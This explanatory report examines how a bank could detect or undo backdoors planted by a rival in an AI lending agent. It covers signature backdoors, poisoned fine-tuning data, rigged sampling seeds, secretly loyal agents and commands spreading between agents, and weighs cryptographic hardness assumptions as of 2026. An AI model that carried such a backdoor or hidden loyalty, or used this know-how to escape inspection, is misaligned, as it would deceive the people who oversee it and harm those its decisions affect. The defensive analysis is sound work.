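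Comparing answers instead of files would not expose the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an inspector who can query both the original model and the one with the signature backdoor cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. The bank could run the copy and the altered agent side by side for years without seeing a difference.

A mismatch between the files shows that something changed but not why, since converting the weights to a shorter number format would also change most of them. In the noisy image classifiers of Choudhary and colleagues, where their theorem applies, an inspector with the original weights can see that somebody added noise but cannot tell whether the noise contains a hidden direction. The bank doesn't need to know, because restoring the copy undoes the change either way.

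If the files match, the bank can be almost certain that the rival didn't alter the weights, whereas a pass from an ordinary checker would barely have reduced its suspicion. But a match doesn't rule out a backdoor that was already there when the bank made the copy. The rival may also have changed the agent's instructions, stored notes or tools, or the program that runs the weights, so the bank needs copies of these too. To convince outsiders, the bank must have published the fingerprint before the break-in, because otherwise it could have computed the fingerprint from any file.

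### Altered weights without a copy

Without a copy, the inspector again has to work out which procedure produced the weights. If the inspector sees only the model's answers, the signature theorem applies, and no feasible amount of testing can determine this. If the inspector can read the weights, the white-box theorems cover models that honest developers obfuscate and classifiers with noise in their final layers, but not ordinary language models with readable weights. Inspecting an ordinary language model may reveal a backdoor, but finding none isn't enough to certify that the model is clean.

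The bank may have other records that can partly replace a copy. If the agent runs on many servers and the rival reached only a few, most of the weight files will still have the same fingerprint, and the altered ones will not match. The bank may also have recorded the exact numerical scores that the agent gave to past inputs. Running those inputs again would reveal noise in the weights, because the noise would shift almost every score slightly. It would not reveal a signature check, which would leave all the scores unchanged.

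Checking each input as it arrives is a suitable defense against a rival who had only one chance to alter the model. Christiano and colleagues compare this checking to letting the defender modify the model after the attacker. But their guarantee requires the trigger to be chosen at random, and a rival can choose its own.

Cleaning the outputs avoids this problem, because the methods in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* work even if the rival chooses the input. The bank could clean the agent's arithmetic this way, but no comparable method exists for the agent's written assessment of an applicant.

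### Poisoned training data

A rival might affect the training data just by sending the agent messages that the bank later uses for fine-tuning. The theorem in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* then applies if the rival's rule reached the agent only through the labels. It shows that the rival cannot have installed a rule that is infeasible to learn from examples, but the rival may still have installed one that can be learned.

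To recover the rule with the theorem's method, the agent needs as many labelled examples as the rival used. In one of Kaneko's experiments, the attacker's data contained 10,000 triggers. An agent that caught one attack a day would take 27 years to collect that many, although a simple rule may require far fewer examples. Wrong labels increase the number required. If a share η of the labels is wrong, Kaneko's general upper bound on the number of examples grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 1.6 for 10% wrong labels, 4 for 25% and 25 for 40%.

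The theorem covers only models that evaluate the trigger rule themselves, not systems that query a remote server to check whether an input is a trigger. This matters for agents because many use outside services. The rival could use poisoned examples to train the agent to consult a certain website about difficult applications, and keep the secret rule on that site. Kaneko treats this as a network control problem. The bank could log the agent's outside connections and restrict them to an approved list.

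The bank doesn't need to recover the rule if it kept the weights from before the rival's data arrived, because it can return to those weights and repeat the later training without the suspect data.

### Controlled random numbers

In both the random-feature theorem and the theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues, the trainer follows the agreed recipe on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Asking the rival to reveal those numbers would not help. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof still holds when the inspector sees them, because no efficient test can tell them from untampered ones.

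Both constructions rely on a layer of random weights that training leaves unchanged. Language models also start from random weights, but training changes most of them, and neither paper proves that a backdoor planted in the starting weights would still work after training. The bank can avoid the question by retraining with random numbers that several parties generate together.

Agents also use random numbers after training. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a random number determines which one it outputs. A rival who controls these numbers can steer the agent without changing its weights, which would still match the trusted copy. If the agent would approve a particular application in one run out of a hundred, the rival can try different seeds until one leads to an approval, which takes about a hundred attempts on average. Replaying the decision would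 produce the same approval but wouldn't reveal that somebody had selected the seed. The bank should therefore draw these numbers from a source the rival cannot influence.

### A rival that ran the whole training

If the rival trained the agent, it could have used any backdoor construction that fits the model. It also produced every copy of the weights, so a matching hash shows only that nobody has changed them since the rival delivered them. A proof of training would be useful only if the bank had specified the recipe and data and ensured that the random numbers were fair.

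Training a new model on trusted data with trusted code removes the rival's backdoor but produces a different agent, so any certificate would apply to the replacement. Until the replacement is ready, the bank can limit the original agent to tasks whose outputs the bank can clean or check independently.

### Would a far more capable inspector do better?

The bank might ask a much more capable AI to inspect the agent. If the proofs cover the agent's type of model, they also apply to this inspector, because they hold for every algorithm that runs in polynomial time, including those nobody has invented yet. Extra computing power helps little against a 128-bit check, and for the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, even unlimited computing power gives the inspector no more than the stated advantage.

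A more capable inspector could do better by refuting a hardness assumption or finding a mistake in how the rival built the backdoor. Finding a mistake is probably easier. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes AI agents that search for flaws in published cryptographic constructions. Eight constructions failed at their stated settings or claims. One was a commitment scheme, which should tie its user to a single message, but this one could be opened to every message. In all eight, the flaw was in the construction, not in the hardness assumption behind it. A recurring cause was a proof or simulation that used a different distribution from the one stated.

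Backdoors have had similar flaws. The experimental image backdoors of Choudhary and colleagues were far stronger than their theorem allows, and one signature backdoor noticeably slowed its network. A capable inspector would look for such errors first, but a capable rival could use the same tools to remove them before the attack.

### How the hardness assumptions stand in late 2026

Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, concludes from present evidence that the mathematical foundations of digital security are not beginning to crumble (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But the evidence differs greatly between the assumptions behind the backdoors.

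The existence of **one-way functions** is the safest of these assumptions, because there are many unrelated candidates and the signature backdoor needs only one that works. AI has improved attacks on some candidates. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. According to SC Media, the attack breaks seven of the ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster than before, but still requires an impractical amount of data. An 800-fold speed-up is equivalent to shortening a key by less than ten bits.

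The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December affect only some of the cryptography now in use, so they don't rule out one-way functions.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), expects AI to make cryptography more trustworthy unless AI undermines all the hard problems or we live in "Minicrypt", Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world that has one-way functions but no public-key encryption. The signature backdoor would still work in Minicrypt, because signatures need only one-way functions. The random-feature backdoor would lose its protection, because its hardness assumption implies public-key encryption. The obfuscation backdoors would be impossible, because obfuscation combined with one-way functions also gives public-key encryption.

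LWE has withstood attacks on unstructured lattices, the kind that matters for the random-feature backdoor. The new quantum attack that CIRG assessed applies only to structured lattices, and Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that even this attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

A further attack builds on a result from October 2026, when an OpenAI model refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the belief that testing whether a logical formula can be true takes exponential time in the worst case. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) translates LWE problems into a form that the new method can handle. ChatGPT wrote the derivation with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, who offers it for mathematical review. For problems of size *N*, the exponent of the running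 time grows like *N*/√(log *N*) instead of *N*, but √(log *N*) is only about 4.5 even when *N* is 1,000,000. The derivation also extends to unstructured LWE. However, the backdoor theorems require only that no *polynomial-time* attack exists, and this attack takes far longer than polynomial time.

The planted clique assumption, which supports the ReLU backdoor, is still unbroken. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for groups much smaller than √*n*, and cites results on several broad families of algorithms as evidence of hardness. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) proposes public-key encryption based on planted clique and a second assumption. Its version of the conjecture limits an efficient algorithm's advantage only to at most one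 third, for suitable group sizes. That bound alone does not give the negligible advantage that the 2022 definition requires, and an inspector with an advantage of 33 percentage points would be useful to a bank.

Indistinguishability obfuscation rests on well-founded assumptions, according to Bogdanov and colleagues, but is still too slow for practical use. A rival in 2026 would therefore struggle to build the backdoors that depend on it.

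Public knowledge of these assumptions may lag behind private knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing their methods, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the strongest models can break. Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. A commercial AI might therefore refuse to attempt the lattice attacks needed to inspect a random-feature network.

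### Asymptotic proofs and actual sizes

The computational theorems are *asymptotic*, meaning they describe what happens as a size *n* grows without limit. They give no security level for a particular network. For example, an inspector's advantage of 2^(−*n*/1000) counts as negligible because it eventually falls below every inverse polynomial, but at *n* = 500 it is still 71 percentage points.

An attack's asymptotic running time can also make it look more practical than it is. For a fixed number of components, the running time of the quantum attack on structured lattices grows like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. The relevant post-quantum standards use *n* = 256. If all the constants hidden in the formula were 1, the attack would take 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps. CIRG estimates that it would actually take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even for the smallest versions of the standards.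 The standards also reach higher security levels by adding components while keeping *n* fixed, so the formula for growing *n* doesn't directly describe them.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an even clearer example. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm for the main theorem tries every possibility when the formula has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer can store a formula that large, so the algorithm saves no time on any real problem.

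To judge whether a particular backdoor is hidden, an inspector has to estimate how much computation the best known attack would need at the backdoor's actual size. For example, lattice software would easily find a ten-position random-feature key, even though the asymptotic theorem is correct.

### Must the agent always assume a backdoor?

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the risk of a backdoor must always be assumed. Their warning holds for an inspector who sees only the agent's answers, because anyone who can rewrite an agent's program could add a signature check to it. Inspectors who read the weights of an ordinary language model may also miss backdoors.

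For inspectors who read the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues make too broad a claim when they write that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. The white-box proofs don't cover a typical agent, because its weights are readable and training has shaped them throughout. A real rival may also have lacked the time or skill to do more than poison some data, and simple poisoning often leaves traces.

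The agent cannot issue a certificate on the basis of a clean inspection, because a certificate has to rule out backdoors that the inspector failed to find. The inspection can still help the bank decide whether to keep using the agent, since that decision depends on how likely a backdoor is. A good inspection can lower the bank's estimate by ruling out the cruder attacks, which may be the most likely ones.

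### Secret loyalties and groups of agents

A *secretly loyal* AI appears to serve its users but serves somebody else when it matters. The tax authority's model, with its secret list of favoured people, is a simple case. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, which describes that model, doesn't discuss secretly loyal AIs, but its example and the other theorems suggest which kinds of loyalty would be hardest to detect.

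An undetectably backdoored model must behave like an honest one on average, so the backdoor can hide a loyalty that shows only on rare inputs but not one that affects ordinary behaviour. Suppose the agent should choose equally often between two equally good suppliers, but picks the rival's 52% of the time. About 4,900 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If the agent favours the rival only after receiving a signed command, no feasible number of tests would reveal it.

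The signature backdoor would also let the rival keep control of the agent to itself. The bank could record every signed command and still be unable to write a new one. But anyone could resend an old command, because non-replicability covers only *new* triggers. Other agents with the same weights would also respond to it. If one of them forwarded the command, it could spread through the whole group without further action by the rival. Adding a date or a recipient's name to each command would prevent this only if the backdoor checked them.

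Having agents check one another's decisions therefore gives little protection if they all use the same weights. The bank could instead ask three agents from unconnected suppliers and follow the majority. A rival that controlled one of them could change the decision only when the other two disagreed. This protection fails if the suppliers built their agents from the same backdoored model.
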